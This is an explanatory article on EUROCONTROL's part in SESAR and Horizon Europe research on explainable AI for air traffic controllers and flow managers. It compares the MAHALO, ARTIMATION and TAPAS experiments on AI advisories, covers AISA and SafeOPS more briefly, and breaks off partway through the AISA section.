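# EUROCONTROL and European research on explainable AI for air traffic control

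## What EUROCONTROL contributes to SESAR research on AI

EUROCONTROL, the European Organisation for the Safety of Air Navigation, is an intergovernmental body based in Brussels. It coordinates air traffic across Europe for its member states and researches how controllers could handle more of it. SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research) is the European Union's research programme for air traffic management (ATM), the services that keep aircraft apart and match traffic to the capacity of airspace and airports. Since 2020, researchers in several SESAR projects and one large project outside SESAR have tested whether AI can advise controllers or relieve them of some tasks. Most also wanted to know whether controllers trust and use such a system more when it explains its output.

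EUROCONTROL co-founded the body that funds most of the projects, but its role in them varies. Of the seven most relevant here, it was a full partner in two, advised two, supplied a simulator to one and was not a partner in the other two.

### Controllers, flow managers and the black box

A licensed air traffic controller looks after the aircraft in one block of airspace, known as a sector, or at one airport. En-route controllers handle aircraft in cruise, and tower controllers handle those landing, taking off or taxiing. Much of the en-route job is conflict detection and resolution, which means finding aircraft that are due to pass too close together and changing their course, height or speed in time. The usual minimum separation in European cruise airspace is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The controller projects the tracks forward, chooses a manoeuvre, gives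 it to the pilot and checks that it works, while watching perhaps a dozen other flights.

Flow managers work further ahead. Each sector can take a limited number of flights an hour, and when flight plans exceed that limit, flow managers delay aircraft on the ground or reroute them. EUROCONTROL works with flow managers in the national control centres to do this across Europe, as Network Manager, a role the European Commission first gave it in 2011. It also employs controllers at its Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, who handle the upper airspace over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany. Its researchers work mainly at the EUROCONTROL Innovation Hub in Brétigny-sur-Orge, south of Paris. Few other organisations in Europe have network data, a working control room and a research laboratory.

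Both jobs look suited to machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from large amounts of past data instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. The program could propose a solution, called an advisory, to the controller, but the reasoning behind it may be hidden. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the SESAR programme, described such a system as a black box, whose inputs and operations the human cannot see. This description appears in its account of TAPAS, a project on explainable AI for flow management and conflict resolution.

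If a controller receives an advisory to turn a flight 15 degrees left, with no reason given, they can either work the problem through again, so the system has saved no effort, or accept the turn without knowing why, while still being responsible for keeping the aircraft separated. Mälardalen University's *Artificial intelligence improves air traffic control services*, which introduces another of the projects, ARTIMATION, rules out any black-box process in decisions on which human life depends. According to *Improved algorithms for safety and reliability in air traffic management*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, the intended users mostly do not accept or trust automated systems of this kind because the output is opaque and unintuitive.

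The TAPAS team went further, holding in CORDIS's *Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System* that operators must fully understand how decisions are made before they can trust them. As a general rule, this seems too strong. Controllers already trust radar trackers and trajectory predictors because these tools have a track record and are certified, though few controllers could explain the mathematics behind them. Trust can also be misplaced. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's summary of *SafeOPS*, a project that predicted aborted landings, lists overconfidence alongside false predictions among the risks of giving controllers uncertain information. Researchers should therefore test whether explanations produce trust, and whether they lead controllers to trust the right advisories.

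### Terms the projects share, and some they do not

Explainability is a system's capacity to give its user understandable and relevant reasons for an output. Transparency is how far the system shows the information and reasoning behind that output. The two overlap, and the project teams distinguished them differently. ARTIMATION's researchers used "explainability" for both understanding a single decision after the event and understanding how the model works, but "transparency" only for the latter. According to CORDIS's *A smart new system to support air traffic controllers*, the MAHALO team, who studied advice on conflicts, used "transparency" for how far the AI can explain why it acted as it did. This is close to the understanding of single decisions that ARTIMATION's researchers excluded from transparency, so a finding about "transparency" in one project does not apply directly to the other.

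Conformance measures how closely the system's solution matches the one the controller would have chosen. An advisory to turn one aircraft left can come with a full explanation and still be non-conformal if the controller would have turned the other aircraft right.

The projects of 2020 to 2022 also sorted systems by automation level, using the scale in the European ATM Master Plan, the agreed roadmap for modernising the network. The human initiates actions at levels 1 and 2, while at level 3 the system acts and the human monitors it. According to CORDIS, TAPAS covered levels 1 to 3 but focused on levels 2 and 3, and ARTIMATION's researchers developed three similar levels of their own, with the user having most control at the first and the AI at the third. The purpose of an explanation depends on the level. A controller who must approve an advisory needs reasons to accept or reject it within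 seconds, while one who monitors a system that has already acted needs to notice when it has gone wrong.

Nearly all of this was exploratory research, the earliest stage of SESAR's work, in which teams try out ideas and early prototypes before industrial development. Engineers rate a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) lists CODA, a project on a digital assistant that adapts to the controller's mental state, as a level 2 project, which means that its concept has been formulated. A good result at that stage justifies building a better version and testing it again, but it is far from enough to show that a tool is ready for a control room.

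### Founder, contributor and landlord

The SESAR Joint Undertaking is a partnership between public bodies and the aviation industry. The EU and EUROCONTROL founded it in 2007, and its present form, the SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking, dates from November 2021. The EU, EUROCONTROL and the other members fund it, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Bi-Annual Work Programme for years 2024-2025* (2024).

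On 15 December 2022 the partnership and EUROCONTROL signed an agreement setting out EUROCONTROL's renewed role. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking (2022), EUROCONTROL's commitment to SESAR 3 can reach EUR 500 million through in-kind contributions (work, such as staff time, and facilities rather than cash) and additional activities. EUROCONTROL agreed to carry out development and validation for the work programme and to advise on the future architecture of European airspace. It also supplies programme management support, information technology and logistics, and houses the partnership's offices in its Brussels headquarters. These obligations are based on Articles 157 and 158 of the EU regulation that established SESAR 3.

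The EUR 500 million is a maximum for the whole programme, of which AI for controllers is a small part.

EUROCONTROL has led a SESAR industrial research project without using the partnership's money, which shows how a contribution in kind can work. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Grant Agreement for Members number 874477* (2019), an older contract, lists EUROCONTROL as both the project's coordinator and a "beneficiary not receiving JU funding".

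EUROCONTROL helped to found the body that funds SESAR projects and then takes part in those projects itself, which is awkward. The first SESAR programme partly guarded against this in its long-term research, where independent reviewers evaluated and selected the tenders.

### From the first long-term projects to Engage

That long-term research formed a separate package, Work Package E, outside the main industrial programme. EUROCONTROL handled much of its administration. It launched the first call for research networks on behalf of the joint undertaking, as CORDIS's *New call for tender* records, and then the first call for projects, which closed in October 2010 according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The joint undertaking issued the second project call in its own name in 2012, as CORDIS's *Second call for SESAR WP-E Research Projects* shows. EUROCONTROL also produced the closing account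 of the package, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015). Universities, research centres and companies led the projects.

The package comprised two networks, 40 projects and 20 PhDs, and funded about 75 organisations. Several ideas behind the later AI projects first appeared there. In MUFASA, researchers gave controllers advisories in simplified traffic tasks and told them that the advisories came from either a colleague or an automated system. Conformance was one of the factors they studied. The C-SHARE team, led by Delft University of Technology, worked on a display that would show the rationale for conflict advisories. NINA's researchers measured controllers' brain activity, eye blinks and heart rate, aiming to develop automation that adapts to mental workload. CODA's team took up the same aim a decade later.

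The later projects drew on people as well as ideas from the earlier ones. Delft and the Center for Human Performance Research took part in MUFASA and later in MAHALO. Deep Blue, a human-factors consultancy in Rome, led NINA and later coordinated three of the seven projects below.

The final report calls the weak connection between these projects and the rest of SESAR an ongoing problem. It also reports that teams had trouble getting flight plans, radar tracks and delay data, and that some had to buy them. It recommends many small projects, with at most EUR 1 million each. ARTIMATION and SafeOPS later received EUR 999,375 and EUR 997,750 in EU funding, respectively.

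Engage, the knowledge transfer network of the second programme, SESAR 2020, was partly an answer to the weak connection. It was meant to bring in new researchers and align exploratory with industrial research. The University of Westminster coordinated the consortium, and EUROCONTROL was a full member. Two EUROCONTROL staff, Dirk Schaefer and Marc Bourgois, were among the six people who wrote the network's proposals for future work in *Research and innovation insights* (Cook, Schaefer and colleagues, 2022). Engage funded ten PhDs and built a searchable repository of SESAR results. It also brought together the AISA, MAHALO and TAPAS teams working on AI, who presented in the same session of an online workshop that Westminster and EUROCONTROL organised on 3 September 2021, as the University of Zagreb reported.

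AICHAIN, a SESAR exploratory project whose scientific coordinator came from EUROCONTROL, started from the difficulty over data. Airlines hold information that would improve traffic predictions, but it is commercially sensitive. AICHAIN's researchers worked on federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model. A blockchain was to keep a common record of these exchanges. The project dealt more with privacy between organisations than with explaining AI to controllers.

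### EUROCONTROL's place in seven projects

The table gives the seven projects whose studies bear most directly on AI support for controllers and flow managers.

| Project | Dates | Funder | Coordinator | EUROCONTROL's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | 2020 to November 2022 | SESAR Joint Undertaking | Deep Blue | Advisory board |
| TAPAS | 2020 to 2022 | SESAR Joint Undertaking | CRIDA, Madrid | Supplied the INNOVE simulation platform |
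| ARTIMATION | January 2021 to December 2022 | SESAR Joint Undertaking | Mälardalen University | Advisory board |
| AISA | June 2020 to November 2022 | SESAR Joint Undertaking | University of Zagreb | Not a partner |
| SafeOPS | January 2021 to December 2022 | SESAR Joint Undertaking | Technical University of Munich | Not a partner |
| HAIKU | September 2022 to August 2025 | Horizon Europe, outside SESAR | Deep Blue | Partner |
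| CODA | September 2023 to February 2026 | SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking | Deep Blue | Partner |

MAHALO's *International team with complementary expertise* lists five consortium members, including the Swedish air navigation service, and lists EUROCONTROL separately, on the advisory board. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* covers the project's final reporting period.

Sources differ on EUROCONTROL's role in ARTIMATION. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ARTIMATION* page has two lists of participants, one with four organisations and one that adds EUROCONTROL. Mälardalen University, which coordinated the project, lists the same four as participants and places EUROCONTROL on the External Advisory Board, alongside the Swedish supplier Saab Digital Air Traffic Solutions. As coordinator, the university is the better authority on who was in the consortium, and the SESAR page's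 longer list may include EUROCONTROL because it was an adviser.

EUROCONTROL contributed INNOVE, a simulator of the Network Manager's systems, to TAPAS. The TAPAS team connected their AI tools and a flow manager's working position to it so that flow managers could try the tools on realistic network traffic.

AISA's researchers worked on giving a machine situational awareness, a picture of the traffic that it could share with the controller. TU Braunschweig's list of AISA partners includes the Swiss air navigation service Skyguide but not EUROCONTROL, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *AWARE* entry does not list EUROCONTROL among the participants in AISA's successor. SafeOPS included the German air navigation service DFS and two airlines, according to the project's *From Prediction to Decision Support*. Projects could therefore have operational expertise without EUROCONTROL.

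CORDIS's *AI Digital Assistants for aviation safety* records that the EU funded HAIKU under call HORIZON-CL5-2021-D6-01, in the climate, energy and mobility part of Horizon Europe. HAIKU is therefore not a SESAR project, though it often appears in lists of them. It was also much larger than the other projects. The EU paid EUR 5.8 million of its EUR 8.2 million total cost, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, an entry in the European Commission's transport research database, while CODA received EUR 1.9 million. The German research centre DFKI lists EUROCONTROL second among HAIKU's partners, after Deep Blue.

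EUROCONTROL staff contributed some of the ideas HAIKU published. *The Future Impact of Digital Assistants on Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2023), written from the Innovation Hub, discusses assistants that would do more than today's machine-learning tools, which mostly provide information. Kirwan (2024) describes human-AI teaming that goes well beyond giving advice with an explanation. It is a collaborative relationship in which the AI may decide what to do, carry out its own tasks, negotiate with the human crew and even reconsider its goals.

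EUROCONTROL is one of nine participants listed in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *CODA* entry, along with IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations. It also did some of the project's early work, contributing to the May 2024 draft of CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024), according to the plan's revision history. That draft followed a review by the partners.

### The 2025 call

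EUROCONTROL announced that it will take part in 21 of the 42 projects selected in SESAR's 2025 call, which start from mid-2026 and run until 2029. In this latest round of funding, EUROCONTROL puts most of its effort into industrial projects. It takes part in 18 of the 25 industrial projects and coordinates five of them, but takes part in only 3 of the 17 exploratory projects and coordinates one.

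Industrial research also receives most of the money, EUR 230 million of the call's EUR 254 million in EU funds. Two of the industrial projects that EUROCONTROL leads concern trajectory-based operations, in which everyone involved works from a shared, continually updated prediction of each flight's path. One of them, NET-TBO 2, aims for technology readiness level 6, meaning a prototype that works in a realistic environment. Validation at that level requires simulators and operational staff, which EUROCONTROL has. The only exploratory project it leads, DiFeRent, is about new flight rules for drones and air taxis.

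## Experiments on explained and personalised advice: MAHALO and ARTIMATION

The MAHALO and ARTIMATION teams both gave controllers AI-generated advisories for conflicts between cruising aircraft, with and without explanations. In MAHALO the explanations made no consistent difference. ARTIMATION's researchers first reported that controllers preferred the display without an explanation, and later reported that an explanation lowered workload and made people more willing to use the tool.

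MAHALO's researchers also varied conformance, an idea they took from the earlier MUFASA project.

### MUFASA's replayed solutions

The MUFASA team tested conformance without building any AI. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the method. In a first session, 16 experienced controllers each solved the same conflict four times without knowing it was a repeat. The researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories. In a second session, half the advisories replayed the controller's own solution and half replayed a colleague's different but safe solution, according to the aerospace magazine *Leonardo Times*. The controllers believed all the advisories came from automation.

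Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. Yet TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that they rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or 23.8 per cent. A controller may therefore reject even a perfect copy of their own past decisions about a quarter of the time.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, studied what affects acceptance of automation with 14 Swedish participants. The nine trainees accepted 77.8 per cent of the advisories that matched their own style and 66.7 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A more informative display did not change how many they accepted, though they found it easier to understand. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, but some admitted afterwards that they had accepted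 advice they disagreed with, so acceptance alone is a weak measure of what controllers think of an advisory.

The rejections more likely occurred because controllers vary. Westin found that they were consistent about broad strategy, such as whether to send one aircraft behind the other, but not about the direction of the turn or the exact heading. This was a problem for the MAHALO team, who wanted a machine to learn each controller's style from a few hours of data.

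### MAHALO's nine combinations

Westin, Borst and colleagues report MAHALO's main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Every controller worked with all nine combinations of three kinds of advisory and three displays, so the researchers could compare each person's responses across conditions. Thirty-four controllers took part in Italy and Sweden, but the researchers excluded two because of faulty data. That left 18 in the Italian trial, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in the Swedish trial, with an average of 16.5 years.

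The controllers worked on SectorX, a research simulator from Delft whose radar display and support tools follow those at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre. In a pre-test, each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand. These came from six traffic scenarios, each shown six times and rotated so that the controllers would not recognise it. Each scenario contained two aircraft at the same altitude on course to collide.

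The team planned to train a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, on these solutions. The input was a picture of the conflict, and the label was what the controller had done, for instance "aircraft A, 11 to 15 degrees right". Trained on all the controllers' solutions, the network worked well enough to produce *group* advisories, which reflect what controllers in the sample typically did. It did not work for individual controllers, because 36 examples were too few, so the researchers built the *personal* advisories by hand, looking for patterns in how each controller had solved the repeated conflicts.

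The third kind, *optimised* advisories, were not based on the controllers' preferences. They came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and keeps those that score well. Here the program tuned an existing conflict-resolution algorithm in which other aircraft repel each flight and its destination attracts it, as if they were electric charges. The program adjusted the separation the algorithm aimed for and how far ahead it looked, and scored well if the aircraft stayed apart and deviated little from their routes.

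The main experiment followed four to six weeks later and used two of the six conflicts. In one, the two aircraft converged at an angle of 68 degrees. The optimised advisory in Italy appeared about 20 seconds into the run and turned one aircraft by around 15 degrees, so that the two would pass 6.6 nautical miles apart. The controller saw this advice in one of three ways:

- The plainest display drew a line along the new heading.
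- The second added a solution space diagram around the aircraft, with red zones for the headings that would cause a conflict and green rings for speed.
- The third added a short text about the solution, including the separation it aimed for.

The controller could accept the turn, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. In Sweden, controllers could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. An automated agent did the routine work, such as handing flights over to the next sector.

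Each controller completed 18 runs, one for each combination in each of the two conflicts. The team recorded whether controllers accepted the advisory, how long they took to respond and how far they changed the planned separation. Controllers also rated their agreement, their workload, how well they understood the advisory and how closely it resembled their own solution.

### Conformance mattered, but not in one direction

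Agreement ratings show how much the results depended on the place and the conflict. A p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of advisory had no effect.

| Trial and conflict angle | Separation the optimised advisory aimed for | Advisories that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over personal and group (p = .003) |
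| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, over group (p < .001) |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimised (p < .001) |

Controllers' responses to the advice followed a similar pattern. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they changed the planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advisory was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In the Swedish version the order was reversed, with averages of 2.02 for optimised advisories and 0.70 for personal ones. Swedish controllers also responded faster to personal than to group advisories in that conflict (p = .003).

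One reason is that "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. The Swedish advisories came much later, 96 to 114 seconds into the run, and aimed for wider separation, because the researchers had given the learning program different options. They therefore analysed the two trials separately, so each result comes from 18 or 14 people and a single conflict.

The personal advisories were a bigger problem, because they were based on six solutions per conflict and most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn or the separation. With the plainest display in the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the personal advisories as less like their own solutions than the optimised ones (p = .005). The Italian result is poor evidence against personalisation, since the advice there was hardly personal. According to CORDIS, every advisory also moved only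 one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly.

The choice of display had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, the results tended against explanation, with acceptance and agreement sometimes highest for the plain line. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, as the display became more informative, agreement rose for group advisories but fell for personal and optimised ones.

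The most useful analysis split the controllers at each site into two halves, according to how close the separation they had left in the pre-test was to the one the optimised advisory aimed for. With the full explanation in the Italian 134-degree conflict, the closer half typically did not change the planned separation, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles (p < .001). In Sweden, the median changes were 1.05 nautical miles for the closer half and 3.24 for the other (p = .038).

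In the Italian 68-degree conflict, the half of the controllers whose preferences were further from the optimised advisory agreed with it more than the others did when they saw only a line (p = .031). When they saw the text, they agreed with it less than the others, but the difference was not significant. Some controllers may have been content with the turn until they read how close the aircraft would pass.

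Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of site and conflict allow 84 comparisons between the halves. Eleven were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the 11 favoured the closer half, so there is probably a real effect, but any single significant difference could be due to chance.

### Should an explanation raise acceptance?

The MAHALO team had expected controllers to accept more advice when displays were more transparent. After seeing the results, they argued that raising acceptance was the wrong aim. If an explanation shows what an advisory is trying to achieve, controllers can compare this with what they want, so acceptance should rise for good advice and fall for bad advice. CORDIS records a thought experiment in which the automation works poorly and transparency rightly makes controllers agree with it less. Telling good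 advice from bad is harder in conflict resolution, because there is often no single best solution and controllers differ over how much separation is comfortable. Westin and colleagues therefore want transparency to help controllers understand the advice and make an informed decision about it.

The argument is convincing, and it means that a higher acceptance rate alone does not show that an explanation works. But MAHALO did not test this argument. None of its three kinds of advisory was deliberately faulty, and the optimised ones all aimed for more than the usual five-mile minimum separation. A direct test would include bad advisories and count how many of them controllers catch with and without the explanation.

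The project's data do not fully support its design guidelines. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude that highly personalised advice with low transparency brought the greatest benefit, and that a system doing the right thing needs no transparency. But a controller who cannot see the system's reasoning needs another way to check whether it is doing the right thing, and the Italian controllers did not favour the personal advisories. Another of their guidelines seems safer: the system should look for the best solution, take the controller's preferences into account where it can, and explain any departure from them.

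### ARTIMATION's heat maps

ARTIMATION's researchers ran their experiment at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Their advisories came from a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with many candidate solutions, each a set of flight paths for the aircraft involved. It scores them on how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are and how many turns the controller would have to order. It then keeps mostly the better candidates, combines and alters them, and repeats.

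*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of presenting the algorithm's chosen solution. The "black box" display showed the new flight paths, the instructions in order and the minimum distance between the aircraft. The heat map added the other paths that the algorithm had tried, blurred into coloured areas. Green marked changes that would keep the aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red marked those that would not. Controllers could use the map to see whether a left turn would also work, or how long the turn could wait. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the solution that would still work if the controller delayed.

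The 21 participants watched 45 seconds of recorded traffic, studied one of the displays for up to a minute, drew the solution they would give and answered questions. Hurter and colleagues report ten experts and 11 students in their abstract, but 11 experts and ten students when describing the method. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) also reports 11 experts and ten students, with the same ages and job histories, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same people. Most of the experts were instructors at the school, and the students were about to leave for their first control centres.

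The participants wore a headset with eight electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. The researchers calculated two scores from it:

- *Workload* was the strength of theta waves at the front of the head divided by that of alpha waves further back. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha tends to fall.
- *Approach-withdrawal* was the difference in alpha waves between the right and left sides of the front of the head. The researchers treated a higher score as a sign of acceptance.

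### Two papers, opposite answers

In the 2024 paper, participants found the black box more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) or the storyboard (p < .001), and understood its advice better than the storyboard's (p = .030). Their trust did not differ between the displays. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the black box because it was simpler and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Some participants worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar screen. Hurter and colleagues recommend against giving explanations when controllers have to act quickly.

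The journal *Brain Informatics* accepted the second paper in November 2025. Cartocci and colleagues compare only the black box and the heat map, and reach a much more favourable view of explanation. With the heat map, the EEG workload score was lower for both experts and students (p = .034), and participants were more willing to use the tool (p = .048). The approach-withdrawal score also favoured the heat map, but not significantly (p = .070). The heat map made no significant difference to how much participants thought the tool would improve their work (p = .620). Students expected more improvement than experts did, whichever display they saw.

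The finding on willingness contradicts the earlier paper. Both teams combined the same two questions, whether participants would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the interface. Hurter and colleagues called this measure acceptability and found that the black box scored higher, while Cartocci and colleagues called it willingness to use and report that the heat map did. Leaving out the storyboard could change the p value, but it should not reverse the order of the other two displays. The interviews fit the 2024 result far better, so the later finding is unreliable unless the researchers can explain the reversal.

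The workload result has no such contradiction, but it is modest. By the paper's figures, the display accounted for 1.6 per cent of the variation in workload scores, while differences between individuals accounted for about 90 per cent. The researchers also tested four outcomes, and after a standard correction for multiple tests, neither the workload nor the willingness result would be significant. Cartocci and colleagues call their results exploratory. They suggest that such displays could reduce errors, but they measured participants' ratings of the tool's effect on their work and did not score the solutions participants drew. A lower workload score could mean that the heat map made the problem easier, or that people put less effort into checking the advice.

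### Why the projects seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between MAHALO and ARTIMATION comes from disagreement between ARTIMATION's own papers. ARTIMATION's 2024 findings are consistent with MAHALO's: experienced controllers gained little from extra information about a solution and sometimes liked it less. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, which asks controllers what they need from explanations, reports that earlier methods had not done better than a black-box baseline either.

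The remaining ARTIMATION result is lower workload on EEG, and MAHALO has no equivalent measure. MAHALO's controllers rated their own workload at the end of each run, and the display did not affect those ratings. Brain activity can change without the person noticing, so both results could be right.

The baselines also differed. MAHALO's plainest display gave only a new heading, and the separation that the advisory aimed for appeared in words only in the fullest explanation. ARTIMATION's black box showed the minimum distance between the aircraft, the full path and the order of the instructions, so it was fairly transparent by MAHALO's standard. MAHALO's researchers were mostly testing whether controllers benefit from knowing what a solution will achieve, while ARTIMATION's were mostly testing whether they benefit from seeing the alternatives.

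The tasks in the two projects gave participants different reasons to want an explanation. In MAHALO, the traffic kept moving until the controller responded. In ARTIMATION, participants could study a single conflict with nothing else to watch, which should favour a detailed display such as the heat map. The participants also differed. Everyone in MAHALO was a working controller, while nearly half of ARTIMATION's participants were students, who were more open to the tool in general. This difference probably matters less than the difference in tasks, because Cartocci and colleagues found no sign that the heat map affected students' and experts' workload differently.

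### Explanations away from the radar screen

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), the two teams agreed that explanations are most likely to help in tasks without tight time limits and when the controller and the system approach a problem differently. They presented their joint recommendations to experts at the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). ARTIMATION's participants also saw a use for the heat map in training, where there is time to discuss why one solution is better than another. Two warned that students who use such tools too early might copy the algorithm before developing their own strategies.

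ARTIMATION's other study was on one of these slower tasks, predicting flight delays. People use delay forecasts to plan, and can usually spend more time on them than on a conflict.

ARTIMATION's successor, TRUSTY, focuses on remote digital towers, where controllers see the airport through cameras instead of a window. Hurter and colleagues say it aims to make AI decisions in these towers more transparent and trustworthy. ARTIMATION's heat map may not suit this work. Most of the project's expert participants were en-route controllers, and Cartocci and colleagues expect tower controllers, who have less time to decide, to need much simpler cues, such as colour-coded alerts.

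## Simulator trials of prototype systems: TAPAS, AISA and SafeOPS

The MAHALO and ARTIMATION researchers tested explanations on one conflict at a time. Three other teams studied how a whole tool might fit into the job. The TAPAS team connected working AI to a network simulator and to Spain's air traffic control platform. The AISA team ran a monitoring system on recordings of simulated traffic. The SafeOPS team gave tower controllers scripted warnings to find out how they would use them.

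### TAPAS: delaying flights a day ahead

The first TAPAS prototype was for flow managers planning the next day's traffic. It looked for hotspots, sectors where demand exceeds 110 per cent of capacity, and tried to remove them all at once by delaying flights on the ground or keeping them at lower levels. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe the prototype in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

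The program simulates 24 hours of traffic in ten-minute steps and treats every flight as an agent, a separate decision-maker. At each step, the agent does three things:

1. It calculates the demand in each sector that its flight will cross.
2. It identifies the hotspots among those sectors and the measures that could relieve them.
3. It adds between 0 and 10 minutes to the flight's delay, up to a maximum set in advance.

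A deep Q-network makes these choices. It is a neural network that learns from repeated simulation how good each option is likely to be. Its output includes no explanation, so the researchers trained a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. For any flight, the flow manager can see what favoured the chosen delay and what would have favoured a different one. These explanations describe the tree, so they apply to the network only as far as the tree imitates it accurately.

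The team trained the network on 2019 Spanish flight plans from a EUROCONTROL database. For the trial, they loaded sectors and flights from some of Madrid's busiest days that year into INNOVE, EUROCONTROL's network simulator. They had excluded those days from the training data. Operational staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation service, spent one day learning the tools and two days using them at automation levels 1 to 3. The researchers observed them, gave them questionnaires and held debriefings.

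Participants found the tools useful, though the explanations were sometimes hard to access. They thought the step-by-step account of how the algorithm reached its solution was too much for daily operations but would probably help in certification and training. They wanted instead to see how much delay the solution saved, how many flights it affected and what it did to each sector.

At level 2, the flow manager had to accept or reject each proposal as a whole, even though one proposal might deal with hotspots in several sectors. Explaining a single flight's delay could not solve this problem. Participants also wanted a guarantee that the algorithm did not favour any airline or country, and checking that would require comparing delays across many flights.

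The flow managers considered level 3 feasible for this task and asked for few explanations as long as the tool worked. They already rely on CASA, EUROCONTROL's slot-allocation algorithm, which calculates each flight's delay when a flow manager limits the traffic through a sector. Valle and colleagues call CASA a black box that operators trust because it solves the imbalance.

CASA is good evidence that people can trust a system that does not explain each output. It is weaker evidence that they would trust a neural network in the same way, because CASA's basic rule, "first planned, first served", is public and flow managers have seen its results for decades. The trial left CASA out. At level 1, which was supposed to represent current practice, participants had to calculate the restrictions by hand, which made it easier for the higher levels to do better.

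### TAPAS: resolving conflicts in the air

The second prototype was for en-route controllers, who have minutes where flow managers have hours. Every 30 seconds it receives radar tracks and flight plans from SACTA, the Spanish control platform, and projects each flight ten minutes ahead. If two aircraft are going to lose separation, a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses from a short list of manoeuvres:

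- climb or descend by one flight level;
- turn by 10 or 20 degrees;
- speed up or slow down by seven knots;
- fly directly to a waypoint on the flight plan.

Another component then checks whether the aircraft is following the instruction.

This prototype had no separate explanation module. The researchers expected that controllers would have little time for explanations and that most solutions would be self-explanatory, so they concentrated on showing the situation clearly. One table listed each conflict with the aircraft involved, the time left, the predicted separation and a red bar for severity. Another table ranked the possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the problem.

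ENAIRE controllers tried it for three days on two Madrid sectors above 34,500 feet, several months after the flow-management trial. A pseudo-pilot, a person playing the flight crews, responded to their instructions. The controllers worked without the planner who would normally help them.

The controllers needed little training and found the alerts and proposed actions very useful. The separate map of the conflict gave them no information beyond what was already on the radar screen. The tool was first displayed on a second screen, and they much preferred it after the team moved it onto the radar display, because they did not have to look away from the traffic. They wanted the tool to show one solution by default instead of a ranked list, with the option to look for more. They also wanted the solutions to take into account basic facts about the flight, such as the highest altitude the aircraft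 can reach.

Controllers tended to accept instructions they disagreed with if these solved the conflict, as some of the experienced Swedish controllers had in the earlier acceptance study. Most said more information would not have changed their understanding, since they could usually understand the situation from experience. This is a reason to leave out explanations for experts handling familiar traffic by hand, but it is weaker evidence for leaving them out for controllers who have spent years watching a machine do the work.

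The participants themselves considered levels 1 and 2 feasible but had mixed views on level 3. Many expected that controllers who only monitored would gradually lose the skill to take over. When the researchers made the prototype malfunction at level 3, the controller noticed in every run and solved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues say this was to be expected from well-trained controllers, and conclude that level 3 needs further research in conflict resolution.

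The project's message changed between the two trials. After the first, the SESAR Joint Undertaking announced that the results had helped confirm explainability as a key element in trust. TAPAS's *Explainability and Trust*, a set of closing slides, ranks trust above explanations for the operator, but adds that explanations have to build that trust beforehand, mainly in certification and training. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, the project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, compares the problem to chess. He says that some moves are self-explanatory and others need a lot of explanation, but that beyond a certain complexity users simply have to trust the logic.

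The slides' position fits what participants said, but neither trial tested it. Valle and colleagues report the views of "most users" or of users "in general" without giving counts. Nobody compared a group trained with explanations against one trained without them.

### AISA: a machine that monitors the same traffic

To give the machine its own picture of the traffic, AISA's researchers stored facts about each flight and the airspace in a knowledge graph. This is a database that records how things relate to each other, such as which altitude an aircraft is cleared to or which military area a route crosses. A reasoning engine applies rules to these facts. For example, to check whether a climbing aircraft will reach the right altitude before it leaves the sector, the engine calculates the climb rate the aircraft needs and compares it with the current rate.

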